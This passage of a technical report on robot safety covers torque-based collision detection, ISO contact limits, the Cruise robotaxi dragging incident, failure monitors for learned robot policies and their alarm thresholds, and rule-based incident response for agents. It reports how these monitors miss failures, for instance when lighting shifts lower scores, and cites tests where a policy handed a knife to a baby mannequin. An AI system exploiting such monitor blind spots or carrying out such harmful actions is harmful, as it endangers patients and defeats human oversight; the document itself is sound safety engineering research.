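r stays at zero until something touches the arm, then climbs towards the external torque, quickly at first and then more slowly. An arm with seven joints has a separate r for each joint.

Suppose the arm hits a bed rail, which exerts a steady torque of 10 newton-metres (N·m) on one joint. After t seconds, r = 10 × (1 − e^(−Kt)). If K is 50 per second and the alarm threshold is 4 N·m, r crosses the threshold after about 10 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at one metre per second travels a centimetre. A torque of 5 N·m triggers the alarm after 32 milliseconds, and a torque of 3.9 N·m never triggers it.

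A larger K gives a faster alarm but also lets through more sensor noise. In simulated collisions with a human head, Haddadin and colleagues found that K should be at least 500 per second for almost immediate detection. On the real arm, noise, delays and model errors limited K to between 25 and 75 per second.

Simpler methods have worse gaps. One monitors the arm's energy, but a push changes the energy only if the arm moves along the direction of the push. In one experiment, this method failed to detect a strong vertical force on a stationary arm, even after the arm began to move sideways. Another method compares the torques with those recorded during a practice run. That works for a factory arm that repeats one movement, but a learned policy produces a new movement each time. The momentum observer works for any movement because it uses the torques the motors actually apply.

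### Why light contact goes unnoticed

The equation for r assumes a perfect model of the arm. In practice, r deviates from zero even when nothing touches the arm, because sensors are noisy, friction changes with temperature and load, and the masses in the model are slightly wrong. Engineers therefore run the arm through many movements without contact, note the largest r at each joint, and set the threshold a little above it. According to Haddadin and colleagues, this threshold limits false alarms but misses light contacts and can flag soft ones late.

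They set the thresholds on their own test arm at 5% of each joint's maximum torque, or 9 N·m at the two joints nearest the base, 4 N·m at the next two and 1.75 N·m at the last three. These thresholds, which they describe as rather sensitive, caused no false alarms anywhere in the arm's reach.

It would still miss the drip line. If the line catches the elbow 40 centimetres from the shoulder and pulls with 5 newtons, it produces at most 2 N·m of torque at the shoulder joint. The pull would have to exceed about 22 newtons to reach the 9 N·m threshold, and the needle might be out by then. A hospital that wrote the 5-newton requirement would have to ask for a more accurate model of the arm, or for a skin after all.

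A load in the gripper makes contact harder to identify. In one experiment, the arm carried a 2.4 kg mass that had not been entered in the controller, and the observer reported a steady downward force of about 23.5 newtons. That measurement was correct, but the observer can't distinguish an unexpected load from a person pulling on the arm.

An error in the assumed load can also hide a pull. Suppose the hospital robot's software assumes a full one-litre saline bag, but the bag is half empty. The observer then estimates a false upward force of about 5 newtons. If a line pulls the gripper down with the same force, the two cancel and the estimate is zero. The pull has to reach about 10 newtons before the estimate crosses a 5-newton threshold. Weighing each load after picking it up would remove most of this error, if nothing is touching the arm then.

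Another remedy is to filter out slow changes in r. A wrong load produces a steady error, whereas a hard impact produces a sudden jump, so the filter allows a lower threshold for impacts. But it also removes the signal from slow squeezing, such as when an arm gradually presses a hand against a mattress. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running several filters side by side, which would cover both cases but add more thresholds to tune.

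### From detection to reaction

Choosing a response takes more information than an alarm that something has touched the arm. Haddadin and colleagues divide collision handling into seven stages. Before contact, the robot tries to avoid or soften the collision. It then detects the contact, locates it, identifies the force, classifies the event, reacts, and decides whether to resume the task. They don't think avoidance alone can be enough, because people generally move much faster than geared robot arms.

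The last joint with a raised r shows which segment of the arm something has touched, because a push can't twist the joints beyond the point of contact. A push on the forearm, for example, can twist the elbow and shoulder but not the wrist. In one test, a person blocked the moving arm by hand at its fourth segment. The estimates rose at joints 2 and 4 but not at the joints beyond them, so the software identified the correct segment.

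The next stage calculates the direction and size of the force and uses them to locate the contact. In tests with a 1 kg mass placed at six positions near the end of the arm, the calculated positions were off by 0.4 to 1.2 centimetres. This calculation assumes a single contact. If a patient grips the forearm while the gripper rests on the bed, joint measurements alone can't separate the two forces. Contacts close to the base are also hard to measure, because they load too few joints.

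Unlike these stages, classification depends on what the robot is doing. A nurse pushing the arm aside, the arm swinging into a nurse, and a bag landing on a shelf as planned can all produce the same r. The software therefore needs information about what contact the task should involve at that moment. With a learned policy, that information may never have been written down.

Reacting to contact takes much longer than detecting it. The arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop after the person blocked it. In another experiment, the arm struck a crash-test dummy's head at two metres per second, and the contact lasted about 10 milliseconds. The observer took about 5 milliseconds to detect the contact after the force began to rise, partly because the arm flexed, and this left too little time for any reaction to soften the blow. Detection can limit what happens next, such as a second impact or a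 squeeze, but only a lower speed or a lighter arm can limit the first impact.

### Contact limits for shared workspaces

The standard for industrial robots therefore limits the impact itself. ISO (2025) revised ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations. The revision drops the term "collaborative robot" and describes only applications as collaborative, because an arm that is safe with a sponge in its gripper may not be safe with a knife.

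The revised standard includes requirements for "power and force limiting", in which a person may touch a moving robot but the contact must stay below set limits. The limits themselves are in Annex M, which is guidance and not a formal requirement. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried the methods for setting them over unchanged from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. These are some of the force limits, in newtons:

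| Body region | Sustained contact | Brief contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 | No higher limit |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 320 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 |

Brief contact means less than half a second. Pressure has separate limits because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat pad at the same force.

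The figures come largely from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults until each person felt pain. Those tests applied pressure slowly. The limits for brief contact are doubled based on other evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The highest safe speed is

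v = F × √((1/m_R + 1/m_H) ÷ k)

where F is the force limit, m_R the mass of the robot that takes part in the impact, m_H the mass of the body part, and k the stiffness of the tissue. The specification takes m_R as half the arm's moving mass plus its load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg. For a forearm, the usual values are 2 kg and 40,000 newtons per metre, which give a limit of about 1.2 metres per second.

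That assumes the forearm can move away. A forearm lying against a bed rail can't recoil, so the 1/m_H term drops out and the speed limit falls to about 0.5 metres per second, or 0.25 if the robot arm keeps pressing and the limit for sustained contact applies. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification adjusts the force limits for sustained contact but doesn't change the collision model for a trapped limb. They recommend the stricter formula wherever someone could be trapped.

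ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, now has a category, Class I, for arms too weak to need much monitoring. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot has no more than 10 kg of moving mass, moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second and pushes with no more than 50 newtons. That force is below the onset of pain at every point on the body that the Mainz researchers tested. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only performance level b, while those of other robots generally need level d. Ferraro and colleagues warn that the finished installation may still need a higher level, for example because of the tool on the arm.

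None of this formally covers the hospital robot, because the new edition excludes healthcare robots and service robots that interact with the public, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues' *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The exclusion makes sense, since a frail patient may bruise at a force that a healthy volunteer barely noticed. The limits also apply only to force on the body, and a robot could pull out a patient's drip needle with a fraction of the 140 newtons allowed on the hand.

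### When stopping is the wrong reaction

Stopping is the simplest reaction to a collision, but Haddadin and colleagues point out that it can leave a person blocked or held in place. If the hospital robot's arm has pinned a hand against a bed rail, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. The arm should instead go slack or reverse along its path. Staff also need a way to free someone when the power is off, so ISO's standard lists movement without drive power among the topics for the instruction handbook.

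The observer can help to tell a trap from a bump. After a bump, the person recoils and r falls back towards zero, but in a trap r stays high after the arm has stopped. The difference matters because backing away from one surface can push a trapped hand harder against another. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots* (2023) treats the two cases separately for robots that move a platform on several linked legs. It too uses a momentum observer, and it calculates the line along which the outside force acts and how close that line passes to certain joints.

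A legged robot may be unable to stop where it is. To stop walking, it has to put a foot far enough ahead of its centre of mass to catch itself. In the standard simplified model, that distance is v × √(h/g), where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the foot has to land about 30 centimetres ahead. If an emergency stop freezes the legs before that step, the robot falls.

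A 68 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 75 centimetres releases about 500 joules, whereas a 10 kg arm moving at half a metre per second carries 1.25 joules. In many cases, it is probably better for the arm to yield while the legs keep working, so that the robot can step to a standstill and then sit or kneel. A monitor can calculate where the next foot has to land and raise an alarm when that point moves out of reach, which gives more warning than waiting for the body to tilt.

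Contact is also harder to detect on legged robots, because the floor pushes on them all the time. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) therefore tries to separate the force of a collision from other disturbances. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) explains that even in a flat, two-joint model, a contact has three unknowns (its position and two components of force), but the joints provide only two measurements. An additional force sensor can supply the missing information. *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* (Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin, 2017) stresses that engineers have to design carefully how the robot keeps its balance while reacting to a contact, and that this relies on good information about the contact.

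A study group at IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable without power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are drafting an ISO standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid on a hospital ward.

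72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that China has proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots and allowed 18 months to develop each one. Public comments opened on 3 December 2026. The most discussed proposal covers ethics, including emotional dependence on robots. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* puts Chinese production at more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, with over 100,000 expected for the year. Many of these robots will therefore be in use well before these standards are finished.

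### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so outsiders can check only part of it (Koopman, 2024).

Exponent found that, before the impact, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (about 30 km/h), Smart Cities Dive reports. An ordinary event data recorder would probably not have recorded such an impact, but Cruise's software registered a collision.

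According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the pedestrian fell out of view of the robotaxi's lidar, a laser sensor for detecting objects, and the left wheel ran over her before the car halted. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over to the kerb instead of making an emergency stop. It moved forward about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

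The car's estimate of its own position was also wrong. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving over had little benefit. Covering 20 feet would have taken nearly two seconds at the car's top speed during the manoeuvre, and must have taken longer in practice. The momentum observer on a robot arm would have raised an alarm in less than a hundredth of that time, so detection speed wasn't the problem.

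Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision because it clears the lane. Smart Cities Dive notes that people had already complained that Cruise cars were getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles. The rule to pull over failed because it depended on classifying the collision correctly. In terms of the stages for a robot arm, the car detected the contact but got its location and classification wrong, then reacted based on those errors.

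In November 2023, after California had suspended its driverless permits, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. A software update kept the car stationary in such cases.

Staying put after a collision is safer partly because it requires less information about what happened. A stationary car can't drag someone, even if its software hasn't located that person. But the software still has to determine which collisions require the car to stay put, and someone eventually has to decide when it can move.

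The Cruise car detected the collision, then dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach a safe place. A requirement to detect every collision and then bring the vehicle to a safe state would therefore not have prevented the dragging. The requirement also has to state what the vehicle must establish before it moves again. For example, after any impact, the vehicle could be required to account for every person it was tracking nearby, and to assume that anyone it can no longer find is under the car until a camera or a human shows otherwise.

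This rule applies only after an impact, which is rare. Tracked people often disappear behind parked cars and other pedestrians, so applying it all the time would produce far too many false alarms. A few unnecessary waits for a remote operator are acceptable to avoid driving over someone, but on a fast road the operator would need to answer within seconds.

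## Detecting when a learned policy is failing

Torque sensors and collision detectors respond to a force, but a learned policy can fail without producing one. *SAFE* (2025) describes simulated runs in which a robot arm failed to grasp an object and then carried out the placing movement with an empty gripper. Every motor, joint and program worked normally, so there was no fault code.

A conventional program can return an error and stop when it can't find the saline bag in an image, but a learned policy usually has no equivalent response. Its network converts any image into a movement, even one unlike anything in its training, and the arm carries out a bad movement as smoothly as a good one. *SAFE* cites evaluations in which vision-language-action models succeeded on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. A hospital that gives its robot new tasks could therefore see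 many more failed deliveries with no increase in fault codes.

### What a monitor can watch

Researchers have tried five main kinds of evidence:

- Internal features, the numbers that the policy's network computes on the way from an image to a movement. They may look different when the task is going badly.
- Proposed movements. If the policy plans to reach left and a moment later plans to reach right, something may be wrong.
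- Unfamiliar observations, such as a camera image unlike those from successful runs.
- Progress on video. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judges whether the task is moving forward.
- Predicted consequences. A separate network estimates what the scene will look like after the proposed movement and how risky that scene is.

All of these detection methods can miss failures or raise false alarms. A policy may confidently deliver to the wrong bed while its features stay steady and its plans stay consistent. An image may be unfamiliar only because someone has repainted the corridor.

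Two measures of accuracy appear throughout this research. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 50% on both.

### SAFE: scoring the network's internal features

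SAFE trains a small second network to read the policy's features:

1. Engineers run the policy on many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
2. At each time step t, they save the features from the policy's last layer, a long list of numbers e_t.
3. The small network g turns each list into one number, and a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total, s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)). Another version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.
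4. Training pushes the scores up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones.
5. During a new run, the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that engineers have set from other successful runs.

The method relies on the finding that features from failing runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. In one example, the features entered that region only after the robot dropped a pot. A monitor trained on some tasks might therefore work on others.

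*SAFE* tested this with several policies in two simulators, holding back some tasks from the monitor's training. On those new tasks, the running-total version had an average ranking score of 78%, against 74% for the best rival. The rival only measured how close the current features were to stored features from failed and successful runs. The small gap suggests that most of the useful information is in the features themselves, and that the choice of scoring network matters less.

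The real-world test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, 780 in total. The running-total version again ranked first. It added less than a millisecond to each decision, so a hospital robot could run it continuously. But the hospital would need access to the policy's internal features, which the supplier of a closed model may not provide.

### Sentinel: consistency and progress

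Sentinel, first published in 2024 and now a chapter of Agia's dissertation, needs no failed runs for training. It has one part for erratic movement and another for stalled progress:

1. The policy draws many possible action chunks from the same observation. The original work used 256, according to *SAFE*.
2. The robot carries out the beginning of one chunk, and the policy then draws a new set from a new observation. The old and new sets both cover some of the same future moments.
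3. A measure called STAC calculates the statistical distance between the two sets over those shared moments. A large distance means that the policy's plans have changed abruptly.
4. Separately, a vision-language model watches the video and answers a question about whether the robot is making progress.
5. Either part can raise the alarm.

Suppose the hospital robot keeps pulling at a locked cupboard. Its plans are consistent, so STAC is likely to miss the problem, but the video shows no progress.

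Drawing so many chunks is slow with a large policy. Liu and colleagues measured 224 milliseconds per decision for STAC with 32 samples, including the policy's own computation, against 67 milliseconds for the policy alone. STAC's accuracy also varied widely on new simulated tasks in the SAFE experiments, where it had the best ranking score of any method with one policy (85%) but did no better than guessing with another (48%). Those experiments used only ten samples per decision and left out the video part, so the full system would probably do better.

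### FAIL-Detect: learning only from success

Failed runs can be costly to collect, and nobody should collect them beside real patients. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore compared ways of detecting failure from successful runs alone. One of the two best, according to *SAFE*, was a score called LogpZO. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the formula they used to reproduce it. The method has four steps:

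1. Engineers collect successful runs and convert each observation into a list of numbers, h.
2. They train a network to calculate a shift, v(h), that carries familiar observations towards a cloud of random points centred on zero.
3. During a new run, the failure score is the squared length of h + v(h). A familiar observation should land near the centre and get a low score, while an unfamiliar one tends to land further out.
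4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that can change over the course of the run.

The weakness of this monitor is that it may raise an alarm over something unfamiliar that the robot can handle, such as a new brand of saline bag. FAIL-Detect evaluated only policies trained for a single task, where novelty is a better sign of trouble. When *SAFE* adapted LogpZO to policies that perform many tasks, LogpZO's average ranking score fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones, even though this version also learned from failed runs.

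### What the 2026 monitors add

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that take little compute and need no failed runs. One is the distance between the policy's current features and those from its training data, scaled so that a deviation counts for more in directions where the features vary little. The other compares each action chunk with the one before it and divides the mismatch by the arm's speed, since a one-centimetre change of plan matters more when the arm is fitting a connector than when it is crossing a table. The monitor also smooths this second signal over time, because a policy may change its plan once for a good reason.

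They tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, using roughly 80 runs for each policy. Their main score combines the share of failures the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The monitor scored higher than STAC in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and policy. On a precise stacking task with the policy π0.5, it scored 0.96 against STAC's 0.87, and it also did better on a measure that rewards early alarms. On a long kitchen task with the same policy, it scored 0.74 against STAC's 0.92. The monitor added 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision.

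*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information. It looks only at the movements that the policy proposes, so it could work with a closed model. It calculates the mismatch between successive chunks and the overall size of the current chunk, since oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network with about 24,000 parameters combines these signals with the elapsed time and a description of the task. When the researchers scored only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe's ranking score on new tasks averaged 74% across four simulated settings, compared with 65% for SAFE.

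In training, SAFE treats every part of a failed run as failing. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, even the good grasp counts as failure. To address this, Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, adds two training rules that teach the network to find the moment when the run went wrong, while still needing only one label per run. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should also exceed the average before it.

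Hide-and-Seek had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in simulation. The comparison used 150 test runs of new tasks in each of three random splits. With the OpenVLA policy, Hide-and-Seek scored 83% and SAFE scored 78%. With π0, Hide-and-Seek scored 89% and SAFE scored 80%.

The difference in timing was larger. With OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms an average of 2% of the run's length before the failure began, while SAFE raised them 27% of the run's length after. In a one-minute delivery, Hide-and-Seek would be about a second early and SAFE about 16 seconds late. This result is less favourable to SAFE than its own tests, which suggested that it could flag failures early and possibly before they happened. In the newer comparison, GPT-5.2 marked when each failure began, and human raters agreed with 91% of the markings they checked.

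Park and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as the monitor. Its balanced accuracy was 71% and it took 2.3 seconds per decision, compared with 84% and a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might be more accurate but would probably be no faster.

Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, scores both the current image and the predicted result of the next movement, which makes it useful when the scene still looks normal but the next movement would spoil it. To check that the prediction depends on the movement, they swapped in movements from another run of the same task, and the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

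On 150 simulated OpenVLA runs, half of them failures, the complete monitor had a balanced accuracy of 77%, and its first alarm came on average a third of the way through a failed run. This average counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. FIPER, a 2025 monitor that flags unfamiliar observations and uncertain movements, was more accurate at 81%, but its first alarm came four-fifths of the way through. For a robot holding a glass vial, the monitor with the earlier alarm may be the better choice, even though it is slightly less accurate.

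Three of these groups also published counts or balanced accuracy from physical robots:

| Monitor | Robot and tasks | Test runs | Result | Best rival in the same test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide-and-Seek (Park and colleagues) | xArm 6; new tasks with cubes and with kitchen items | 40 per group | 91% and 97% balanced accuracy | SAFE: 80% and 88% |
| ReAP (Liu and colleagues) | Two AgileX arms; folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | 40 per task | 71%, 90% and 80% balanced accuracy | 69% (SAFE), 89% (LogpZO) and 80% (FIPER) |
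| ActProbe (Huang and colleagues) | Unitree humanoid; picking up a pear and a milk carton, both new tasks | 12 per task | 6 and 5 runs judged correctly | SAFE: 2 and 3 runs |

ActProbe compares well with its rivals, but it judged only 11 of 24 runs correctly. Either a monitor that always raised an alarm or one that never did would have got at least 12 right, depending on how many runs failed. The test was very hard, because the monitor had trained only on a different robot in simulation, but a hospital still couldn't use a monitor with that record.

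Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same monitor. With OpenVLA on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 82% in tests by Park and colleagues and 69% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from the training labels. Liu and colleagues retrained SAFE with labels that rise gradually during a failed run, which made its alarms earlier but less accurate. With the original labels, SAFE reached 80% in their tests, but its first alarm came on average 93% of the way through a failed run.

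### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold. Most of these monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past successful runs to limit false alarms on new runs. It works with any score and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose a hospital has records of 50 successful deliveries and wants no more than 5% of successful deliveries to set off an alarm. Huang and colleagues use a rule that works as follows:

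1. Run the monitor on all 50 deliveries and note the highest failure score in each.
2. Sort the 50 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α), where n is the number of runs and α is the permitted false alarm rate. Here, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45. Round up to 49.
4. Use the 49th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new delivery exceeds it.

This works because, if a new successful delivery resembles the 50 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in 50th or 51st place, which has a probability of 2/51, or about 3.9%. With the 48th smallest score as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or about 5.9%, which is over the limit.

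The 5% limit applies to the average false alarm rate over all the sets of 50 deliveries the hospital might have recorded. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. With 50 deliveries, there is about a 28% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 5%, and about a 3% chance that it is above 10%. Recording more deliveries narrows this spread.

A 5% limit is also too loose for a busy hospital. Forty robots that each make 20 deliveries a day could produce 40 false alarms a day, ten times as many as the snagged-line requirement allows. Setting a threshold that meets that requirement's limit of 1 in 200 takes at least 199 successful runs, and with exactly 199 the threshold has to be their highest score. A higher threshold makes the monitor miss more failures. Park and colleagues average their results over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, so their accuracy figures come from settings that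 could give this hospital 120 to 200 false alarms a day.

Failure scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes, so *SAFE* and Park and colleagues let the threshold change over time. They use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score and normal spread at each moment, and the rest to determine how far above the average the threshold must be for whole runs to stay below it. Setting a separate 5% limit at each moment would not be enough, because a run with hundreds of moments has hundreds of chances to exceed it. Seligmann and colleagues keep one constant threshold because their runs vary too much in length, as do hospital deliveries that involve waiting for a lift.

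Combining monitors weakens the limit on false alarms. ReAP raises an alarm when either of its two parts crosses its threshold. In one test by Liu and colleagues, with a 15% limit on each part, the parts separately flagged 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and together they flagged 21, or 28%. Two 15% limits guarantee only that the combined rate stays below 30%. An engineer who wants an overall limit of 5% can set each part's limit to 2.5%.

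This kind of conformal prediction does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. A monitor that scored runs at random would still meet the 5% limit while missing about 96% of failures. In the same ReAP test, the combined monitor missed 13 of 75 failed runs.

Engineers could apply the same method to failed runs. They could take the highest score from each of 50 failed runs and set the alarm to go off at the second-lowest of those scores. They would then expect to miss no more than 2 in 51 similar failures, but the threshold might be low enough to cause constant false alarms. Future failures would also have to resemble past ones, which is harder to assume than it is for successful runs because a robot can fail in many more ways than it can succeed.

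### Moving the robot to a new building

The false alarm limit holds only if new successful runs resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and it means roughly that the order of the runs carries no information. Fifty deliveries on the same ward in the same month may come close to meeting it. Moving to a new building breaks it, because all the old runs come from one place and all the new ones from another.

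Suppose the threshold from the old building is 0.62, and 12 of the 50 successful deliveries there had a highest score above 0.52. In the new building, glare from a polished floor adds 0.10 to every score. About 12 in 50 successful deliveries now cross the threshold, and the supervisor would notice this 24% false alarm rate within a day.

If dim lighting instead lowers every score by 0.10, false alarms almost disappear. A failed delivery that would have scored 0.70 in the old building scores only 0.60 in the new one, and the monitor raises no alarm. The false alarm rate stays under the 5% limit while the monitor catches fewer failures, so a hospital that tracked only false alarms would think the monitor had improved.

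Experiments on new tasks are the nearest evidence, and they give reason for caution. Park and colleagues set their thresholds from familiar tasks and acknowledge that the condition then holds only approximately on new ones. Hide-and-Seek lost little accuracy, but the accuracy of a simpler monitor based on feature distance fell from 67% to 51% with OpenVLA. Liu and colleagues recalculated ReAP's thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks, which should restore the false alarm limit, but balanced accuracy was still only 68%. Changing the thresholds could not fix this because the scores had become less informative.

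After a move, the hospital should therefore supervise a new set of deliveries, confirm that they succeeded and recalculate the threshold. One robot could make 50 deliveries in two and a half days, but spreading them over different wards, shifts and weather would be better, because 50 trips down the same sunny corridor provide much less information than 50 varied ones. Staff should also stage some failures away from patients, such as a dropped bag or an empty grip, to check that the monitor still detects them. They should repeat these checks after a software update to the policy, because the update can change the features and movements that the monitor uses.

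### Task failure and safety incidents

All these monitors are trained or tested on whether the robot completed its task, but a safety protocol is about whether anyone was harmed or could have been.

Many failed tasks are harmless. If the hospital robot can't pick up a bag of saline in the storeroom and stops trying, the delivery fails and nobody is in danger. An alarm is still useful because a nurse is waiting for the saline, but the failure doesn't need an emergency response.

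A robot can complete its task and still cause an incident. Suppose the robot sets both bags down by the right bed, but its elbow pulls out the patient's drip on the way. The run is still a success by the usual definition. If engineers train the monitor on this run, it learns to give that movement a low failure score. If they use the run for calibration, it counts as an example of normal operation. Pulled drips are rare, so few would end up in the data, but milder problems may be common. If the arm passes too close to a patient's face in one successful delivery out of ten, the monitor will treat close passes as normal.

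The argument for using task failure anyway is that failures are common and easy to label. Park and colleagues collected 120 natural failures in 320 runs on their real robot. A hospital whose forty robots make a total of 800 deliveries a day, with one snagged line per 20,000 deliveries, would need about eight years to collect that many snags. Some failures also have the same causes as incidents. For example, a policy that keeps changing its plan may both drop the bag and hit the bed. Seligmann and colleagues report that their consistency signal catches failures in which the robot behaves dangerously.

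The overlap may be small in practice, though. Suppose 2% of deliveries fail, the monitor catches 80% of those failures, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of successful deliveries. Over 20,000 deliveries, it would produce 320 correct alarms and 980 false ones. The single snagged line might not trigger an alarm, because the bag could still arrive on time. Even if it did, the supervisor would have to find that alarm among 1,300.

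A failure monitor can't replace the torque limit on the arm. Seligmann and colleagues say that their monitor can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and that safety-critical deployments around people can't rely on it alone. A better arrangement would have the torque monitor stop the arm at once, and the failure monitor slow the robot and alert the supervisor to look.

Engineers can also label each run for whether the task succeeded and whether anything unsafe happened, and leave unsafe successes out of the calibration set. Assigning the safety label takes more work than checking whether the bag arrived, because someone would have to review video or sensor records. These monitors may still miss a skilful movement that is dangerous only in context, such as handing a knife to a toddler. Detecting that may require a language model.

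## Detecting actions that are dangerous in context

Suppose a child visiting a ward asks the hospital robot for a bottle on its tray, and the bottle contains disinfectant. The robot picks it up, holds it out and lets go once the child has a firm grip. The torque and task-failure monitors probably wouldn't raise an alert, because the arm meets no unexpected force and the handover succeeds.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as handing a baby (played by a soft mannequin) a toy or a knife. They trained a vision-language-action model on safe tasks only, then ran 100 trials of each instruction. Overall, the arm succeeded in 46% of the safe trials and 40% of the dangerous ones. It handed over the toy in 89% of trials and the knife in 82%.

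The small gap is not good evidence of caution. In simulation, the same type of model completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%. Many of the other runs probably ended harmlessly because the arm dropped something or missed its target.

The safe and dangerous versions of an action differ in what the objects are and who is present, and a language model that accepts images has learned a good deal about both. Engineers can give it a picture or description of the room, a record of what the robot just did, and a plain-language rule such as "no child is holding a cleaning product". The model then checks whether the scene breaks the rule, and engineers don't have to define a cleaning product by its shape or colour. But an inspector can't test this check as easily as a force limit, which can be tested by hanging a weight on the arm.

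### How AIR works

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, apply this idea to incident response. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response, and it works with agents that write code, use a web browser or control a simulated robot. Each rule has three parts:

- **Trigger:** the action that makes the rule relevant, such as "pour".
- **Check:** a description of the incident, such as liquid on an electrical appliance.
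- **Remedy:** what the agent should do about it, such as switching off the appliance and then cleaning up the liquid.

In one of their examples, a household agent fills a mug with coffee, carries it to a television that is switched on, and pours. AIR then works as follows:

1. When the pouring is finished, AIR selects the rules with "pour" as their trigger and ignores the rest.
2. The agent's own language model compares each selected check with the state of the room, the latest observation and the most recent steps.
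3. If a check matches, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule, called a guardrail rule, that describes the kind of plan that led to the incident.
5. From then on, AIR compares each new plan with the guardrail rule and blocks a matching action before it starts.

The original rule checks the state of the room after an action, while the guardrail rule checks what the agent intends to do. AIR can therefore prevent a repeat, but usually only after the first incident has happened.

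A robot parked across a fire door is a good case for such a rule. In AIR's format, a rule for the hospital robot could look like this:

```
rule @blocked_fire_door
trigger park
check
  the robot is standing where it would block a fire door
  or stop the door from opening fully
remediate
  move clear of the door without pushing past anyone,
  then confirm from a new camera image that the door can open;
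  if either step fails, call the supervisor
end
```

After the first incident, the agent might write a guardrail rule that blocks any plan to park within two metres of a fire door, or a broader one that blocks any plan to stop near a door. The broader rule would prevent the robot from waiting for a lift or outside a patient's room, so someone should review these rules before they take effect.

AIR also requires named actions, such as the "park" and "pour" skills that a robot's language model might choose from a menu. For a vision-language-action model that outputs only a stream of arm movements, engineers would have to find another trigger, such as the gripper opening or the wheels stopping.

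### The household experiment

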